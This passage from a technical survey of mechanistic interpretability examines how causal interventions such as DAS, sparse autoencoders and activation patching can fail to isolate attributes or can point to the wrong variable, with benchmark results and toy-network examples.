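For new cities, multi-task DAS raised Iso, the score for leaving other attributes unchanged, from 51.3% to 89.8%, but lowered Cause, the score for changing the intended attribute, from 73.0% to 57.1%. Sometimes it avoided side effects by hardly changing anything. On new wordings, ordinary DAS changed a city's language in 54% of swaps, with an Iso of 27.7%. Multi-task DAS had an Iso of 90.3% but changed the language in only 20% of swaps. With new verbs, swapping the past tense (say, from "expanded" to "sealed") while leaving the verb's other forms unchanged worked about 1% of the time.

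### Did the method fail, or does the model keep them together?

Some pairs of attributes were much easier to separate than others. Multi-task DAS could separate a city's language from its continent, but not its country from its language or its latitude from its longitude. None of the five methods that used labels could separate those last two pairs.

The methods may have failed to find a separation that exists in the model, or the model may not represent the two attributes separately. It might store only that Paris is in France and compute the language from the country when a prompt requires it. In that case, no part of the state at "Paris" would encode the language alone, and a swap that changed the country to Japan would also make the model output Japanese as the language spoken in Paris.

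The agreement among the five methods favours the second reading, since they have different training objectives. But all five searched for a linear subspace or a set of entries at a single position, the last token of the entity's name, in one layer at a time, so they would have missed a separation spread over several tokens or layers. The choice of layer also mattered. For a city's country, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so testing only layer 8 would have made the attributes look much more entangled.

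Latitude and longitude stayed entangled even though they are among the least correlated attributes of a city, so correlation does not fully explain entanglement either. Both are, however, answered with a number of degrees. Time zones raise a similar problem because names such as "Asia/Shanghai" begin with the continent, so changing the continent tends to change the time zone's name too.

If a swap changes the country but not the language in cities that weren't used in training, then some intervention on the model can separate the two attributes. Failure is weaker evidence that they are inseparable, because a better method might still succeed. Huang and colleagues accept that a perfect score may be impossible for some pairs, and they treat evidence of inseparability as an insight into how the model organises knowledge. The contrast between pairs is better evidence of inseparability than any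 low score alone, since the same method, applied to the same model and layer, separated language from continent but not from country.

### Layer by layer in newer models

The benchmark *MIB* includes a version of the city task with three attributes for two newer models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Half of the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half ask about another one. *MIB* excludes prompts that the model answered wrongly, so an intervention that copies nothing scores at least 50%. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy for Gemma-2, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

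| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) |
| choosing individual entries | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) |
| choosing sparse autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) |
| copying the whole state | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) |

The DAS figures for Llama-3.1 were within three points of these. Country was again the hardest attribute, so the difficulty was not specific to Llama2-7B. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the raw entries of the hidden state, which was also generally true on the benchmark's other tasks.

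The results also depended on the text that supplied the new value. DAS could swap the country accurately in layers 18 and 19 of Gemma-2 when the source was a question about another attribute. Accuracy was generally lower when the source was a Wikipedia sentence that mentioned the city, and the signal then appeared in the middle layers, at the end of the city's name.

In an addition task, two attributes co-occurred perfectly by accident. The researchers were looking for a variable that records whether to carry a 1, and they used pairs of sums that differ in the carry but in little else. For example, with 17 + 75 = 92 as the base and 11 + 71 = 82 as the source, removing the carry from the base should change 92 to 82. But 82 is also the source's answer, so copying the tens digit of that answer, or the source's whole state, would have the same effect.

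On such pairs, both DAS and whole-state patching seemed to find the carry in the middle layers of Llama-3.1. Random pairs distinguish the carry from the tens digit. For example, with 17 + 25 = 42 as the base and 30 + 47 = 77 as the source, copying the carry should give 32, while copying the tens digit should give 72. The supposed carry variable failed completely on random pairs. The researchers concluded that they had probably found the tens digit, which matched the carry perfectly in the first set of pairs.

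The method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) has the best recent result on *MIB*, roughly equal to that of DAS, and needs less preparation. Instead of a full causal diagram, it requires only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, and it reads the expected answers from the model itself. In one example, a question about the colour of coconuts labels its four options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The source question labels its options K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. Swapping in the position of the source's correct option should make the model answer "A", while swapping in its letter should make the model answer "D". If both questions had used the letters A to D in order, the two swaps would have had the same effect.

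For cities, the intervention should change answers about the swapped attribute and leave other answers unchanged. With the same amount of data and training, the method performed on par with supervised alignment on *MIB*, without labels or hand-picked pairs. On science questions, it followed the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers did. This helps explain the model's behaviour, but it also means that the subspace does not track the truth.

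### Testing sparse autoencoders

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures. One is a version of RAVEL with three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates. For example, a trained mask selects which features to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and the model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French.

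For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained a combination of multi-task DAS and a mask directly on the Gemma-2-2B task, and it scored 0.87. That is much higher than the scores on Llama2-7B, but the Gemma task had fewer attributes and left out latitude, longitude and verbs. The score also doesn't show that the method separated country from language. If every swap of one also changed the other, while all the other attributes separated perfectly, country and language would each have a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0.5. Each would then have a Disentangle score of 0.75, and the average over the six attributes would still be about 0.92.

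Another measure, *spurious correlation removal*, automates SHIFT's test on biographies of professors and nurses. Instead of relying on human judgement, the researchers set to zero the features that contribute most to a separate probe for gender. The score compares accuracies on the balanced set:

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a probe trained on profession itself − accuracy before)

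With the accuracies from the original SHIFT experiment (88.5%, 61.9% and 93.0%), the score would be 26.6/31.1, or 0.86.

In the classifier's training biographies, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so nobody could train a probe for gender on those biographies alone. The researchers have such a probe. The measure therefore tests whether a sparse autoencoder keeps a known cue separate from profession, not whether anyone could discover which variable is the cue.

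*Matryoshka* sparse autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of generality, did best on both measures over the usual range of settings for Gemma-2-2B. As the researchers increased the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000, most other types became worse at removing the cue, while Matryoshka autoencoders generally improved. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that larger autoencoders tend to split a concept such as gender into many narrow features, so removing a few leaves the rest. The Matryoshka advantage did not appear in Pythia-160M, a smaller language model.

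*C²R* (2026) introduces a training method that reduces this kind of splitting, but the method's RAVEL score is about the same as the baseline's. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that the entities and prompts in SAEBench's version of RAVEL are fixed for Gemma-2-2B, so comparing other models requires a new dataset.

### Training features not to overlap

An intervention on one attribute can change another just because their directions overlap. Suppose one attribute lies along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). Moving the hidden state by 10 along the first direction changes the reading of the second attribute by 6. If the second attribute lay along (0, 1), its reading would not change.

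Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, prove a bound on this effect in a simplified linear model. Under some assumptions about how features activate, the average squared error in the output after an intervention is at most

½‖*A*‖² (*d* − 1) *μ* (*Kσ*² + *δ*²)

Here *μ* is the average squared overlap between features, *d* is the number of features, *δ* is the size of the intervention, *K* is the number of features active at a time, *σ*² is the variance of their values, and ‖*A*‖ measures how strongly features can affect the output. The bound is zero when features don't overlap. It cannot reach zero if the autoencoder has more features than the hidden state has dimensions, but training can reduce the overlap.

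One study added a penalty for overlap between features to a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, placed it in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, and fine-tuned the model around it. In 30 maths problems, the study then replaced the feature for one man's name with the feature for another's. Over 3,960 swaps, the new name appeared in the solution 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% of the time with the strictest penalty. Maths accuracy did not change significantly.

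The better name swaps are good evidence that less overlap helps. The unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence of isolation because, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, the name has no bearing on the solution. They also measured how much of the original wording each swap preserved. That share rose only from 76.3% to 77.3% with the strictest penalty and fell with the two milder ones.

This approach changes the model, so it cannot show whether an existing model represents country and language separately. Features at right angles also don't necessarily represent one variable each. In the two-number network, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but both mix truth with popular belief.

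In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) labelled sentences for voice, tense, sentiment and topic. Most sparse autoencoder features responded to only one of these attributes, but steering the feature most closely associated with one attribute often changed several others.

### Attributes that correlate but do not always match

A city's country is a good but imperfect predictor of its language. Madrid and Mexico City, for example, are in different countries but share a language. The attributes in RAVEL are therefore correlated, but never perfectly, as are those in the city tasks in MIB and SAEBench.

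Another advantage of RAVEL over the quiz of well-known capitals is that it has a separate question for each attribute, while the quiz has only one question. Even if every country had its own language, a researcher using RAVEL could still check that a swap changed the answer about the country and not the answer about the language.

Mueller and colleagues came closer to testing perfect co-occurrence. They varied the correlation between two properties, such as positive sentiment and a scientific topic, up to 1.0 in the data used to find features. Supervised probes did best up to a correlation of 0.9. The scores of one type of autoencoder, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, stayed about the same even at 1.0. This fits a theory that relies on assumptions about such pairs, and Mueller and colleagues note that one can't expect to separate completely correlated concepts without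 some assumptions. Their language models had already learned from ordinary text, where positive sentences are often about other topics. The experiment therefore tests whether a method can find a distinction that the model could have learned from its training data, which is easier than finding one when the two properties always occurred together in that data.

None of these benchmarks pairs truth with a proxy for it. A comparable test could ask a model both whether a statement is true and whether most people believe it, then look for a subspace where intervening changes only the first answer. Finding one would show that the model does not use a single variable for both answers. But the subspace might still encode another proxy, such as how likely the text is, if that proxy matched the truth on every statement in the test.

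## How a successful intervention can still point to the wrong variable

If swapping part of the hidden state changes the answer as predicted, that part can control the answer. But the network may not use it in ordinary runs, and it may not carry the variable the researcher was looking for. Unrestricted maps can make even an untrained network appear to follow an algorithm, but linear maps can mislead too, including those that swap only one direction.

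### Two ineffective directions that work together

A swap along a direction *v* of length 1 turns the base state *h*_b into

*h*′ = *h*_b + ((*h*_s − *h*_b) · *v*) *v*

where *h*_s is the source state. It can affect the output only if the two runs differ along *v* and later computations respond to a change along *v*. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, pointed out that two unrelated directions can supply these properties separately:

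- A *disconnected* direction differs between the runs, but nothing later in the network reads it.
- A *dormant* direction would change the output if it moved, but it has the same value in both runs.

Swapping along either one alone does nothing. Now suppose that a disconnected direction *c* and a dormant direction *e* are at right angles, and that the source exceeds the base by δ along *c*. The combined direction *v* = (*c* + *e*)/√2 also has length 1, and the runs differ along it by δ/√2. The swap therefore adds

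(δ/√2) *v* = (δ/2) *c* + (δ/2) *e*

Later layers ignore the first term, but the second moves the dormant direction and changes the output.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. For input *x*, the hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The base input here is 1 and the source input is 5:

| Part copied from the source | New state | Output |
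|---|---|---|
| first number (disconnected) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| second number (dormant) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In ordinary runs, only the third number carries the input to the output. The last swap leaves that number at 1 and still produces the source's answer.

Language models have room for many such combinations. Each layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, includes a *feed-forward block*, which computes 3,072 internal numbers and combines them into 768 sums that it adds to the hidden state. At least 2,304 dimensions of the block's internal space have no effect on those sums, so every direction within them is disconnected.

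Makelov and colleagues tested whether DAS would exploit this on a task in which GPT-2 reads that Mary and John went shopping together and must complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that some *attention heads*, the units that move information between positions, record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use that record to find the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute very little.

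The researchers trained one direction inside that block and another in the hidden state just after it. They swapped the value along each direction between prompts with the two names in opposite orders, which should make the model answer "John". The table shows how much each swap reduced the log odds of the right name over the wrong one. A 100% reduction means the model has no preference between the names on average.

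| Part copied | Reduction in log odds | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| learned direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same, without the part that the later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

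Inside the block, most of the effect depended on a component that provably cannot influence the output by itself. The direction in the hidden state kept nearly all of its effect in the corresponding test, and Makelov and colleagues present it as a success for DAS. It was also close to the direction to which the later heads are most sensitive, with a cosine of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions.

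Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in any feed-forward block between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it. They still found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so what the block had learned cannot explain why such directions exist.

The same mechanism may explain why facts can be edited in layers that do not seem to store them. Other researchers had noticed this with ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one block's weights. In the larger GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and copying the whole block did almost nothing. In layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits were nearly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction, which also needed its disconnected part.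 A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

### The dispute over calling it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these cases interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and argue that the test for an illusion would also reject good directions. In the tiny network, for example, everyone accepts the direction of the third number, (0, 0, 1). It is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. If the swap uses only the second part, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

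That figure depends on the choice of scale. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and lengthening (0, 0.4, 0.2) to match brings the output back to 5. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) then recovers its full effect too. Without the lengthening, the accepted direction keeps 20% of its effect and the misleading one keeps 40%. So the test fails to pick out the misleading direction either way. It should be more informative in GPT-2, where the block's output depends on 768 dimensions rather than one.

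What counts as the network's own mechanism is also ambiguous. In the tiny network, swapping along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4, and swapping along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4. One could say that the network has two active pathways that always cancel until the swap separates them. Makelov and colleagues accept that a change of coordinates makes (1, 1, 0) play the role of the third number. They doubt this reading for language models because it would require almost exact cancellation in nearly every block between two communicating components. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

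However, they do not think the evidence is well supported. The direction in the block reversed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as finding nothing. They also object to measuring log odds, since a fall in probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the log odds without changing the answer. But in the actual experiment, GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and removing 46.7% of those log odds leaves about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with effects of this size could together reverse the answer.

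The criticism of the fact experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a test can support only the hypothesis that the model gives the source's answer after the swap, and many directions could produce that result. Training on many facts and testing on others might have ruled out the misleading directions.

The two groups agree on where GPT-2 keeps the name's position. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, a direction in the hidden state after layer 8 had an interchange intervention accuracy of about 70%, while one in the feed-forward block had 4%, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would not have chosen the block. They also found that the information came mainly from the layer's attention heads, though no single head was enough.

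### Hidden states that no input produces

Swaps can create hidden states unlike any in ordinary runs, and a dormant direction is one example of this wider problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. If a network's states fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible states. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. In language models, they found states outside the usual range after adding a difference of averages, after rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, and after swaps with Boundless DAS.

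On the quiz of well-known capitals, any swap that separates truth from popular belief must create a state that no quiz question produces. Such a state is a problem only if later layers process it differently from ordinary ones. If they use only the sign of some number, for example, replacing 5 with 2 may create a new combination of values without affecting anything downstream.

Grant and colleagues also construct a harmful case. Their network has a hidden state of four numbers, *h*₁ to *h*₄, and three units that each output a weighted sum, or 0 if the sum is negative:

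- unit 1: 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: *h*₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄

The network answers A if its units add up to more than 0, and B otherwise. Each answer has two natural states. Subtracting the average B state from the average A state gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last two rows show what happens when a researcher adds this vector to the B states.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
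|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| first B state plus the vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| second B state plus the vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention succeeds both times, but in the fifth row it works only through unit 3, which is 0 in every natural state. If the researcher first moves that altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), all three units output 0 and the answer remains B.

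The damage may also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a context signal can favour a third answer, C. When the signal is 0, the state in the fifth row leads to answer A, as intended. When it is 0.9, the same state leads to C, although no natural state leads to C at that signal level. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far altered states are from natural ones and repeating interventions in different contexts. They acknowledge that nobody can test every context and that they have no reliable way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

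Their partial remedy adds a term to the DAS training loss that pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states in which the variables already have the values that the swap should produce. In the experiment where Alpaca judged whether a price fell within a range, a small weight on this term made the altered states more natural without lowering swap accuracy. In an artificial classification task, the term also helped the learned subspace work on classes outside its training data.

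This remedy can't be used when a fact and its proxy always occur together. The extra term can set truth to false while popular belief stays positive only if there are natural states for popular myths, and the quiz contains no popular myths.

### When a part moves the output further than the whole

Copying only the part of a hidden state that lies along a learned direction often has a larger effect than copying the entire state (140.7% against 123.6% in the name experiment), even though the full copy transfers everything the network computed at that site. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why.

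Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let *w* measure how strongly the output responds to each number in the state. If we approximate the output's response as proportional to the change in state, a swap along a unit vector *d* changes the output by (*w* · *d*)(*d* · Δ). Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, over any full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to *w* · Δ, the effect of copying the whole state. A swap along one direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole state only if swaps along the other directions have a combined effect of the opposite sign.

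The two-number network shows this exactly because its output is the sum of the two numbers, which makes *w* equal to (1, 1). The base is a well-known falsehood with the state (−3, −1), and the source is a well-known truth with the state (3, 1), so Δ is (6, 2).

| Part copied | New state | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| whole state | (3, 1) | 8 |
| first number, which carries truth | (3, −1) | 6 |
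| second number, which carries popular belief | (−3, 1) | 2 |
| the direction (0.85, 0.53) | (2.24, 2.24) | 8.47 |
| the remainder, along (−0.53, 0.85) | (−2.24, −2.24) | −0.47 |

The two numbers contribute 6 and 2, and the last two directions contribute 8.47 and −0.47, so each pair adds up to 8. The direction with the largest effect mixes truth with popular belief. A researcher who ranked directions by the size of their effect would wrongly choose it over the direction that carries truth alone.

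The largest possible effect of one direction is ½(*w* · Δ + ‖*w*‖‖Δ‖), where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Here that is ½(8 + 8.94) = 8.47. As a multiple of the whole state's effect, it is ½(1 + 1/cos θ), where θ is the angle between *w* and Δ. In the toy network the angle is about 27°, so one direction can exceed the whole state's effect by only 6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7° just before the output of real language models, on tasks with two possible answers. At that angle, a single direction could move the output up to about 3.3 times as far as the whole state does.

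Whether a method finds such a direction depends on what it is trained to do. The usual DAS loss, −log *p*, keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, even beyond the probability that the network gives it on the source input. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this just before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. Across 14 models and 90 tasks, they found 1,124 cases in which some direction could have a larger effect than the whole state. DAS found such a direction in 1,096 of them, with a typical effect between 1.6 and 3.0 times that of the whole state, depending on the model.

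They then trained from the same starting points with a different loss, the squared distance from the effect of replacing the input. The result was typically within 3% of that effect. Because only the loss had changed, this is strong evidence that most of the excess comes from the training objective.

Inside the network, the gap can be much wider. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B is given the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and completes a verdict on the film. Copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of replacing the entire review, while swapping a learned direction there had 86%. Nearly all of the extra effect disappeared when the researchers held the model's attention fixed, so the swap seems to have worked mainly by making later positions attend more to that word.

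In six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, although most of these changes were small. Using a squared-error loss to train DAS to match the effect of replacing the input didn't prevent the excess in these models, because a single site normally produces only part of that effect. Training it to match the effect of whole-state patching at the same site mostly prevented the excess.

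This changes how to interpret some published rankings. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 syntactic tasks, compares methods by how strongly their interventions change the output. DAS's median score was two to three times that of whole-state patching at every model size, which seemed to show that DAS was best at finding the relevant features. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the comparison in six models and found that DAS's lead consisted of effects beyond those that whole-state patching produced at the same places.

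They also found that the benchmark's code had swapped the base and source positions, which mattered on 19 tasks. After they corrected the error, probes and differences of averages scored close to whole-state patching on those tasks, and only DAS still scored consistently higher. CausalGym also reports selectivity, which is a method's score on the real task minus its score on a task with arbitrary labels. By that measure, DAS was no better than whole-state patching on the median task at seven of the nine model sizes.

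Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check with three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever gives the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect as a ratio to that value, and do not count anything above 1 as extra evidence about the site.
3. If whole-state patching has no positive effect but the learned direction does, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

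They also advise repeating each swap with attention held fixed. The check needs only a few extra runs per pair of inputs, but it measures the size of an effect, not its meaning. The hidden-state direction that Makelov and colleagues validated has a larger effect than the whole state, so it would fail the check even though several tests support it. Their misleading direction (1, 1, 0) would pass because it has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

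### A truth subspace that held the model's verdict

A subspace can lie on a pathway that the network uses and still have the wrong label. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (2026) describes a case in three instruction-tuned language models that had to judge whether arithmetic was correct. DAS found what looked like an "arithmetic truth" subspace, because intervening on it could turn wrong predictions into right ones. But on held-out samples, a probe trained on the subspace to detect the truth performed at chance, while a probe trained to detect the model's own prediction was perfectly accurate.

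A subspace that encodes the model's verdict, but not whether the sum is true, can still correct mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 7 + 5 = 13. Copying the verdict "incorrect" from a false sum that the model rejected would fix the error, and so would copying a variable that records whether that sum is true. The two explanations lead to different predictions only when the model misjudges the source sum. If the source is the false sum 4 + 4 = 9 and the model accepts it too, copying its verdict would leave the first error in place, while copying its truth value would correct it.

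The two probe results also imply that the model's predictions on the held-out samples were probably right only about half the time. If the predictions had usually been right, a probe for the truth would have beaten chance even on a subspace that held only those predictions. The samples are therefore a good test, because truth and prediction must have disagreed often. If the model had judged every sample correctly, both probes would have been perfect, and they would not have shown that the label "arithmetic truth" was wrong.

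Lu's correctness directions similarly ranked answers mainly by the model's own opinion of them, but here the evidence also includes an intervention. The intervention changed the answer, but that did not make the label any more accurate. If anything, searching for whatever reverses an answer may favour variables close to the output, such as the model's verdict.

The truth probe's failure applies only to this subspace, and other parts of the hidden state may have contained the truth. Prompting the models to reason step by step restored their performance through computation that bypassed the subspace. Anyone monitoring the supposed truth subspace would have missed the computation that produced the correct answers.

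### Which check catches which failure

These failures call for different controls, and passing one says little about the others.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| repeat the swap without the part that later weights ignore | a dormant pathway inside a feed-forward block | misleading directions in the hidden state, where some later component reads almost every direction |
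| copy the whole state at the same site | an effect larger than the network's own, or a site that the network does not use | a misleading direction with an ordinary effect |
| compare altered states with natural ones, and try other contexts | hidden pathways and delayed side effects | effects in contexts that nobody tried |
| compare with random directions and untrained networks, and test on new inputs | a search that succeeds by luck or by memorising its training pairs | a proxy that also matches the fact on the new inputs |
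| use sources in which the fact and the proxy differ | a subspace with the wrong meaning | any proxy that still matches the fact in those sources |

Several of these checks are easy enough to run every time. Steele and colleagues, for example, say their linear map and random-subspace baseline guard against results that merely reflect a flexible fit. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the hidden state rather than inside feed-forward blocks, then confirming a direction by finding which components write to it and which read from it.

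The last check in the table is the hardest to replace. In the two-number network that answers by popularity, the hidden state is (3P, T), but a researcher might believe that the first number carries truth. Copying that number from a well-known truth into a well-known falsehood reverses the answer, and it does so on every new quiz question. The output depends on both numbers, so there is no disconnected part to remove. The swap moves the output by 6, which is less than the 8 for the whole state and more than the average of 4 for a random direction. The new state, (3, −1), is unlike any that the quiz produces, but so is the state after a correct swap in the network that answers by truth. A popular myth exposes the mistake. Copying its first number into the falsehood changes the answer to "yes", whereas copying truth would not, because both statements are false.
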